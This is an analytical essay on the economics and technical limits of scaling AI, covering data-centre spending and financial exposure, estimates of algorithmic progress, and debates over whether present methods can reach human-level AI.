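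Memory is still scarce. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81 percent in 2027, partly because memory costs more, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. So some of the extra money will go to higher prices rather than more capacity.

In theory, data are less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and that images, audio and video might triple the usable supply. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That token count is within Epoch AI's range but close to the bottom, so planners would have to use repeated, synthetic or non-text data if much of the web turned out to be useless for training.

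The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2029. Since it was published, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which needs less text. Whether this gets around the shortage depends on how much such training creates new abilities rather than bringing out those the model already has from pretraining, which the post left open.

The last limit is that training has to happen in sequence. The network processes a batch of text layer by layer, then works back through the layers to calculate how to adjust its parameters, and it can't start the next batch until it has adjusted them. The processors also spend time sending one another results. Developers can put more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the adjustment.

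Epoch AI expected these delays to matter only for runs at least 15 times larger than the one it thought feasible by 2030. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a different paper, Epoch AI also put the absolute limit far away, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. But it found that on the hardware of the time, runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would already become inefficient, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. So without better networks, buying ten times as many chips would give less than ten times the training.

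Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, found continued growth feasible on all its measures. It listed investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Funding may well be the tightest limit. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 will cost $200 billion.

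### If the forecast is wrong

Servers lose value quickly, whether or not anyone uses them. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If Alphabet spends $100 billion, about $65 billion of that buys equipment that loses nearly $11 billion in book value each year. If the services the equipment was meant to run arrive two years late, a third of its useful life has gone.

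Companies have also promised money they haven't yet spent. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, over four times its planned capital spending for 2026. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total covers leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. It is an upper estimate of possible losses, not a forecast, since many of the purchases will be useful.

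The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) cites Nvidia's financial support for other companies in the industry as an example. If Nvidia guarantees the debts of a company that buys its chips and demand then falls, Nvidia could lose the sales and also have to pay the debts. So far the damage has been small. Major share indices fell by 4 to 6 percent over three months in late 2026, and according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the effects on other markets were limited.

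The risk varies by company. Moody's thinks most of the big cloud companies can take on more debt, and expects more of the risk to move to banks and private credit funds. Moerdler worries more about specialised suppliers that borrow at high rates and depend on customers continuing to rent their machines. A forecast that proves a few years too optimistic might only reduce Microsoft's profits but bankrupt one of these suppliers.

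In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus argued in March 2026 that the case for reaching AGI by scaling was crumbling and that the data centres might eventually need government bailouts. He had already told an audience at the Royal Society that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but his financial warning could hold even if scaling keeps working, because lenders could lose money if it works more slowly than the borrowers promised.

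Marcus wants researchers to look for new architectures, and money and talent spent on scaling aren't available for that. In a small example reported by R&D World, OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, which was expensive and used a different technical approach from its main models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was hard to sustain two branches "in a world where there is limited compute". But Epoch AI found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and answering users, so developers were putting a lot of hardware into experiments. It is unclear how much of that went to ideas far from the current methods.

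### Using the hardware for something else

A common reply to Marcus is that a new method could use the same computers. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this argument. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, and they spent most of that time scaling up. If somebody discovered a better method in 2030, a developer could train it at full size almost immediately, because the data centres would already exist.

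This works best if the discovery comes soon. The post estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened for nine years, there is an even chance it will take at least nine more. This gives a 25 percent chance of a discovery as important as the transformer within three years. The same formula gives a 40 percent chance within six years, which is how long Alphabet expects to use a server. On the post's assumptions, servers bought in 2026 will probably be due for replacement before the new method arrives. The buildings and grid connections would last longer, but they cost less than the servers.

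The new method would also have to benefit from huge amounts of parallel arithmetic. Most variants of neural networks would, but the expert systems of Strategic Computing gained little from faster computers. A discovery that let developers train with far less compute could make much of the existing hardware unnecessary, unless lower prices attracted enough new customers to keep it in use.

Reusing the hardware also does not protect the original investors. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone then needed, and many of them went bankrupt, though later owners made good use of the cable. Because the hardware can be reused, society would get something back from a failed plan, which answers part of Marcus's complaint, but the lenders might not.

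### Earning money in the meantime

AI companies can also point to their sales. In the quarter to September 2026, revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) adds that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and its operating income more than tripled. Customers are paying for existing systems, so these businesses could be profitable even if present methods never lead to AGI.

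But some of this revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it was on course to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it brought in. AI can also reduce a company's income from its existing business. Google earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary ones, and Alphabet's market value fell by a record of nearly $500 billion after it reported its results in October.

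Current revenue also falls far short of what the plans require. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, which is average growth of 77 percent a year. If it reaches the $105 billion it expects in 2027, revenue would still have to grow about 49 percent a year through 2030. Growth this fast is possible, and OpenAI has recently grown faster.

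### Testing before building

A company could limit its losses by paying for a smaller test first. Suppose that building a system costs 100 and there is a 60 percent chance that it works and is worth 200. A company that spends everything at once has an expected gain of:

0.6 × 200 − 100 = 20

Now suppose it can spend the first 20 on a test that shows for certain whether the system will work, and the other 80 only if the test succeeds:

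0.6 × 200 − 20 − 0.6 × 80 = 52

The total cost of a successful system is still 100, but the company saves 80 whenever the method fails. Testing also takes time, so a successful system arrives later and may be worth less. If the delay cuts its value of 200 by more than about 27 percent, the company does better by building at once.

No real test is this reliable, because nobody can be sure how a small system's results will carry over to a large one. If the test gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the expected gain falls to about 31, and a delay that reduces the payoff by 12 percent cancels the advantage of testing. Planners also have less reason to test the scaling curves the more they already trust them. For a planner who believes the chance of success is 90 percent, even a perfect test is worth waiting for only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than about 4 percent.

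Competition raises the cost of delay. Suppose two companies plan to use the same method, which will work for both or for neither. If they finish together, success is worth 200 to each. If one of them tests first and finishes late, it loses half of its 200 to the other. With the perfect test and the original 60 percent chance, the first company can expect to gain:

| First company's choice | Rival builds at once | Rival tests first |
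|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 20 | 80 |
| Test first | −8 | 52 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains more by building at once. The rival faces the same choice, so both build at once and expect 20 each, although they could expect 52 each if both tested first. A company could also skip its own test, wait to see whether its rival's system worked and then spend 100 to copy it, but it would only break even because it would have just 100 to gain.

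If being late reduced the payoff by only a tenth, testing first would be the better choice for both. Nobody knows the figure for AI. Google struggled in 2026 to keep up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, yet its cloud revenue doubled, so a company can fall behind and still do well. But Google hadn't been late in building data centres, and it could rent them out. A company without chips or power would find it harder to recover, since suppliers have sold their memory years ahead and a grid connection can also take years.

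Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". Companies can still delay some of it. According to the Bernstein analysis, OpenAI's suppliers deliver capacity in batches and payment is due as each one starts operating, so delays and cancellations would reduce the bill. A company can also secure land and electricity first, which take the longest to arrange and hold their value longest, and order servers as late as possible. The memory shortage makes this harder, because a company that waits for test results before ordering may then face a delay in getting chips.

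## How much invention the scaling of AI required

The companies building these data centres expect larger training runs to produce better models, because larger runs have done so for years. But developers also changed their methods during those years, so a model from 2026 differs from one from 2017 in more than size. If the changes were routine improvements, this history supports planning around existing methods. If some of them were discoveries, progress that people credit to scaling also depended on ideas that nobody could have scheduled.

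### Four changes of method

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The usual kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. In 2014 researchers added attention, which let a translation network look back at particular words of the original sentence. The Google team that designed the transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence, so the network could process all the tokens of a training text at once. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that a transformer matched a 2014 translation network with about one sixtieth of the compute.

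The transformer is the clearest example of a discovery among the main changes since 2017. A planner in 2014 could have scheduled larger recurrent networks and might have paid for more work on attention, but nobody knew yet that a network would do better without recurrence. The Google team that developed the transformer was trying to improve translation, not to build a chatbot.

The new balance between model size and data, which DeepMind published with Chinchilla in 2022, was much easier to plan. Any laboratory with enough compute could have trained the same 400 models in 2020. A manager could have scheduled the study without knowing what it would find. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that correcting the balance cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

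Training on human feedback also started from a technique that worked. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. By 2020 OpenAI was using it to improve summaries of text. A planner could then have scheduled its use on larger models, but could hardly have guessed how much it would help. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

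### Reasoning models: extension or discovery

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The method combined known ideas. In 2022 Google researchers had shown that large models solve more arithmetic problems when prompted to write down the intermediate steps. The same year, researchers at Stanford and Google had a model generate its own reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those.

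Researchers also expected an advance of this kind. Before o1 came out, Patel reported in his essay *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he spoke to at the big laboratories were "quite confident" they would get self-play to work, in which a model improves by judging its own attempts. They told him there were many easy things left to try but would not say what. Their confidence is some evidence that a planner could have scheduled the advance. However, they were confident about a general direction, and reasoning models came to rely heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, more than on models judging themselves.

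Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.6 percent chance of solving a given problem, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the chance is 96 percent. The same training procedure could therefore fail on a small model and succeed on a large one, and someone who tested it too early would have concluded that it was useless.

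Reasoning models look more like an extension than a discovery, since each ingredient already worked in some form and several groups were trying to combine them. But people could only guess when the combination would work and how much it would help. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that reasoning improved early models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although these models also used much more compute for each answer.

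Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe reasoning models as a paradigm shift. They combined the results of 38 tests to put 179 models on a single capability scale, and found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Their fitted rate of improvement nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the change came in spring 2024, several months before o1. This could mean that something else had already sped up progress, or that the method can't date a change very precisely. In tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

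### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If it needs a tenth as much, its *compute-equivalent gain* is ten. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. However, Erdil and Besiroglu show in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that such an estimate might vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard to reach.

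Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated the yearly improvement by fitting a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three.

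The annual gains from methods and compute multiply. If a developer uses five times the compute with methods that are three times as efficient, the result is as good as the old methods would have given with 15 times the compute. To divide the credit, one has to add logarithms:

share of methods = ln(gain from methods) / [ln(gain from methods) + ln(growth of compute)]

With a threefold gain from methods and fivefold growth in compute, the share of progress due to methods is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.61), or 41 percent. With a sixfold gain it is 53 percent. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is closer to most estimates, the shares are 44 and 56 percent. So even on the lowest of the usual estimates, developers who thought they were mainly scaling up got over two fifths of their progress from better methods.

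This kind of accounting is only approximate. Extending their trend from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that methods contributed a 22,000-fold gain while compute grew about a millionfold, which gives methods 42 percent of the credit. When they instead estimated how much each factor had improved the predictions of particular models, methods accounted for only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement. They also noted that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

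### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The sixfold estimate comes from the 2025 study of 179 models. The researchers first needed to know how much compute alone improves a model. They took three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and found that capability rose by an average of 0.168 units whenever compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The best models of each period were also improving by 0.297 units a year more than their compute explained. The compute that would have produced the same improvement is:

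e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. Extra compute improved the third generation, Llama 3.1, less than the others, so a calculation based on it alone attributes more of the progress to methods and gives a gain of about 20 times a year. A calculation based on Llama 2 gives about four times a year. Ho and colleagues put the whole range at between 1 and 50.

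The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He estimated how fast the compute other developers need to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of 12 levels on an index of ten tests, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median rate was a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each line was about 60-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models.

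Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the 2025 study, objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and still got 16 by one method and 44 by the other. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought a spread from 2 to 30,000 showed that the method was unreliable. Their forecasts were similar. For one level of capability, Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah predicted 13-fold. Shah also agreed that three was too low for catching up.

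| Estimate | Models from | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Predicting text, pretraining only | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025, mostly | Best models, on a combined scale of tests | About 6 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Catching up with a level already reached | 16 to 60 times |

These figures measure different things. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation is very useful for copying a capability, but somebody has to build the larger model first. The 2025 Epoch AI study left distilled models out for this reason, while Scher included them. Putting his 16 or 60 into the formula above would give methods 63 to 72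 percent of the credit, but that result would mostly describe developers who are catching up. Planners at the leading companies can't count on someone else building the larger model first.

The two later estimates also include reasoning models, which spend more compute on each answer, so counting only training compute makes these models look more efficient than they are to use. A weakness of the 2024 estimate is that it assumes every developer's methods were equally good in any given year. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that relaxing this assumption could cut the rate to as little as a ninth. Epoch AI's own best guess, including training after pretraining, is 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

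### Improvements that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, such as the function that transforms each unit's result or the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to 21.7. But the LSTM needed only 7.9 times as much compute as the modern network, so some of the improvements evidently did the same job as others.

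A 7.9-fold gain is much smaller than a 22,000-fold one. To look for the rest, the team trained three kinds of network at a series of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without most of the later refinements, and an LSTM. The lines for the two transformers were almost parallel, so the refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM's line was less steep, so the modern transformer's advantage over it grew with scale. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, a nearly fourfold increase in its advantage that required no new invention.

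Gundlach and colleagues call such an improvement *scale-dependent*, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. They extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, and estimated where the gains since 2012 had come from:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| New balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
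| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. With a small compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold, so most of the measured progress was available only to developers who could afford large training runs.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended that line by a factor of over 100,000, and nobody has trained an LSTM at the larger scale to check it. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 covered a factor of at least 10,000, but OpenAI then built the model and could check the prediction. A small error in the slope would greatly change the figure of 352. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team didn't test improvements in data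 or methods from after 2023. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with size is much more secure than the exact shares.

When an improvement's benefit depends on scale, there is also no single correct way to divide the credit between design and compute. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a small model and cuts it tenfold for a model that uses 1,000 times as much compute. With the new design, the larger model performs as well as the old design would have with 10,000 times the small model's compute. Counting the design first gives it a factor of 2 and compute a factor of 5,000, so the design gets 7.5 percent of the credit on a logarithmic scale. Counting compute first gives compute a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 10, so the design gets 25 percent. Both calculations are correct, because part of the gain requires both the design and the additional compute.

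The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline, for a similar reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the network's parameters for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. An analyst who compares each new model with the LSTM could therefore report rapid progress in methods for years after researchers had stopped improving them.

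In November 2026 Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the dependence of algorithmic gains on scale matters less over short periods. He asks how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing, which is important for forecasts of AI that improves itself. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the newer methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the newer methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller scale.

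Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, which is too little time for compute to grow much, so the distortion is small. This is compatible with the MIT results, which span eleven years of growth in compute and use an old starting point. But he is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

Even if he is right, a second difficulty is that researchers may need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas can also look bad at small scale but good at large scale, as reinforcement learning on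 weak models suggests. Comparing how quickly two designs improve with size, as Lourie and colleagues recommend, should catch some of these cases, but only if the trend appears in models small enough to test with little compute.

### Refinement or luck

On one reading of this history, refinement is itself an existing method. A planner in 2020 could have assumed that methods would become about three times as efficient every year without saying how, just as the semiconductor industry's roadmap included scheduled requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of improvement at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared. Balancing model size and training data, training on human feedback and training models to reason all built on techniques that had worked on a smaller scale.

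Better data is perhaps the best evidence for this reading, because improving data is work that managers can plan and staff. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gain from replacing GPT-2's model recipe with a recent open model's to the gain from better training text. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 developers were filtering the whole web with programs trained to recognise useful text. Data accounted for most of the improvement, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Demand for data work is large, and Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by 2025.

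The other reading is that the plan depended on a lucky discovery. The best evidence for this is the 72 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. If their figure of 352 is right, developers in 2023 who had only LSTMs would have needed over four more years of fourfold growth in compute to reach the same results, and would have had to raise the money without ChatGPT to show investors. Astral Codex Ten argues that new methods have let scaling continue whenever an old one stopped improving with scale. That is true of neural networks, but people study their history because they succeeded. Expert systems also had confident researchers and growing computing power, but researchers found no equivalent of the transformer for them.

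A 2014 plan to build something like ChatGPT by enlarging recurrent networks would probably have failed without a new discovery, while a 2020 plan could have succeeded with techniques that researchers had already tried. But the 2020 planner would have been wrong to attribute the whole past rate of progress to refinement. Without the transformer, the gain in the MIT figures is about 9.5 times over eleven years, or only 1.2 times a year.

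That is too low for the present, because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining and most improvements in data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's progress to accelerate in late 2025, according to a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Refinement may now be producing gains as large as the transformer once did, but the evidence covers only a few years, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the new methods from the effect of the scale that made them work.

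## Are present methods enough for human-level AI?

Planners who expect to build AGI with present methods must assume they won't need another discovery as important as the transformer. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how they define AGI. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list of published objections, counts AI as human-level only when unaided machines can do every task, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use a lower standard, a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields.

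### The argument for sufficiency

People who think present methods will be enough seldom write out their reasons in full. In outline, they argue that:

1. Performance has risen steadily as developers added compute and refined their methods.
2. Critics have repeatedly named things that neural networks would be unable to do, and networks have then done them.
3. Nobody has found an ability that AGI needs and that present methods cannot provide.
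4. Developers who continue in the same way should therefore reach AGI.

Sarma and colleagues use the term "scaling maximalists" for people who treat better algorithms as incidental compared with more compute. This view is hard to defend, because by most estimates better methods have accounted for at least two fifths of recent progress. The weaker claim, that scaling and refinement together will be enough, is the one worth testing.

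AI models' test scores have risen steadily. Their accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, went from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a reason to expect further progress in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", which Scientific American discusses. He argued that since the 1950s researchers had kept building human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computing power had kept beating them.

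Steady progress can become more expensive over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. They think each equal step in ability may need many times more effective compute. If so, performance could rise steadily for years and then stall when the money runs out.

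The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation is a useful warning about current reinforcement learning, but it leaves out efficiency improvements. If the increase is about a millionfold, effective compute growing tenfold a year would provide it in six years. If spending stopped growing and only hardware and algorithms improved, it would take about nine. Both figures assume that efficiency gains, which researchers have measured mostly in pretraining, carry over to reinforcement learning.

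Critics have often been wrong about particular tasks. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM as saying that some AI models could win gold medals in school mathematics olympiads but still failed at simple arithmetic. By late 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed AI systems that had constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, translated a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

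Optimists have a poor record too. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Some barriers also fell only after developers changed their methods. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, notes that some researchers felt something was missing when GPT-4 came out, and that reasoning models and tool use followed. If everyone had thought then that nothing was missing, AI would probably be less capable now. So the fallen barriers are evidence that present methods are enough only if these changes were refinements, as they mostly seem to have been.

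Nobody has proved that neural networks can't reach human level, and the panel of robotics enthusiasts quoted below sees no intrinsic obstacle to machines with human-level performance. But an undiscovered obstacle may still exist, as Lenat's team learned while building Cyc. Some authors claim to have found limits. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) examines three families of modern AI and concludes that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI. Such claims are most useful when they identify a mechanism, because then others can check whether developers are getting around it.

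### Learning after training

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model keeps what it learns during a task only while the text stays in its context, the material it can draw on at one time. Developers can train the model further on new material, but this changes the same parameters that hold what it already knew. A network trained only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

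A longer context would help, but a job might require a far longer one than current models offer. Someone who takes in 5,000 words an hour for 2,000 working hours absorbs ten million words in a year, or about 13 million tokens. Many leading models can handle about one million tokens. In the standard transformer, each token can draw on every other token, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the context length. A context 13 times as long therefore needs about 170 times as much arithmetic for attention.

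In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a proof that attention can't avoid this quadratic growth and concludes that the transformer's worst properties are structural. But the proof is about how much computation attention needs, not what the network could learn with that computation. It also relies on an unproven conjecture about how long certain computations must take. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of a weaker form of that conjecture. If one of them is correct, the conjecture is false too, and the proof no longer shows that quadratic growth is unavoidable.

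Developers give models a way to write notes and look them up later. This works well for facts and instructions, but it is less clear that it works for skills, since reading a page of notes on surgery or negotiation doesn't make a person good at either. The alternative is to retrain the model regularly on records of its work, which uses existing methods but requires a lot of compute and a way to decide which lessons to keep.

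Kriuk (2026) makes a related complaint in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. He accepts that scaling has been very successful at covering more tasks, but argues that it has done almost nothing to let a system change its own structure. A transformer remains a transformer even when the problem is better suited to a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions. This objection seems weak now that models write and run programs. A transformer can write a decision tree, test it on the problem and use the result without changing its own structure.

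### Data, long tasks and new ideas

Present methods need far more data than people do. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on about a trillion words, 10,000 times as many, and recent models use more. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every academic subject. This inefficiency matters for planning only where data are scarce.

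Present methods get too little feedback in much of the work that people pay most for. Pretraining gives a network feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning on a long task may give it a single score at the end. A computer can make thousands of attempts to fix a program in a day, but the results of running a company or choosing which drug to develop may take years to arrive, and nobody can repeat the attempt under the same conditions. Developers can build simulations or ask experts to grade the intermediate steps, but a simulation contains only what its builders know about the situation.

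Unreliability is a different problem, although better training would reduce it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that errors build up when a model produces its output one token at a time. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and never corrects itself has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of success rises to 90 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of success is again 37 percent. Longer tasks therefore require either fewer errors or better repairs, and the growth of METR's time horizons suggests that models have been improving at one or both. However, those horizons are measured at a 50 percent success rate, and an employer would want much better odds.

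The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 24 experienced researchers to review the field. In their report, published in March (AAAI, 2025), they distinguish plausible reasoning, which language models learn from text, from formal reasoning, in which each step provably follows from the last. They want more research on guaranteeing that models' conclusions are correct, especially when models act on their own. Developers have since combined plausible and formal reasoning in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Developers could combine Lean and language models without a new discovery because both already existed. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, so a person still has to check it.

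Perhaps the hardest objection to test is that models depend on human concepts. They learn from what people have written, so they may recombine human ideas without producing a fundamentally new one. The recent proofs show that models can do more than repeat known results. But most of these systems worked on problems that mathematicians had already stated, using concepts they had already defined. A system that did all existing kinds of work well would still be AGI by most definitions, even if it never invented a new branch of mathematics. The objection matters more for a plan that relies on AI to make scientific discoveries.

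A related objection is that learning requires a body. AAAI's chapter on robots argues that text leaves out common sense because writers assume their readers have it, and that a system which only watches the world learns correlations rather than causes. Language models have since done better at common sense than this argument implies. The chapter also concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for a general-purpose robot.

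### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), he wrote that researchers habitually assumed their early successes lay on a continuous path to human intelligence, so that any improvement counted as progress toward it. He credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying this fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

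Steady improvement in test scores, loss or time horizons does not show that present methods are enough for human-level AI, because a method can improve steadily until it reaches its limit. Roland and Shiman's history describes several approaches that progressed and then stalled, including block-moving programs that researchers could not scale up to run a freight yard.

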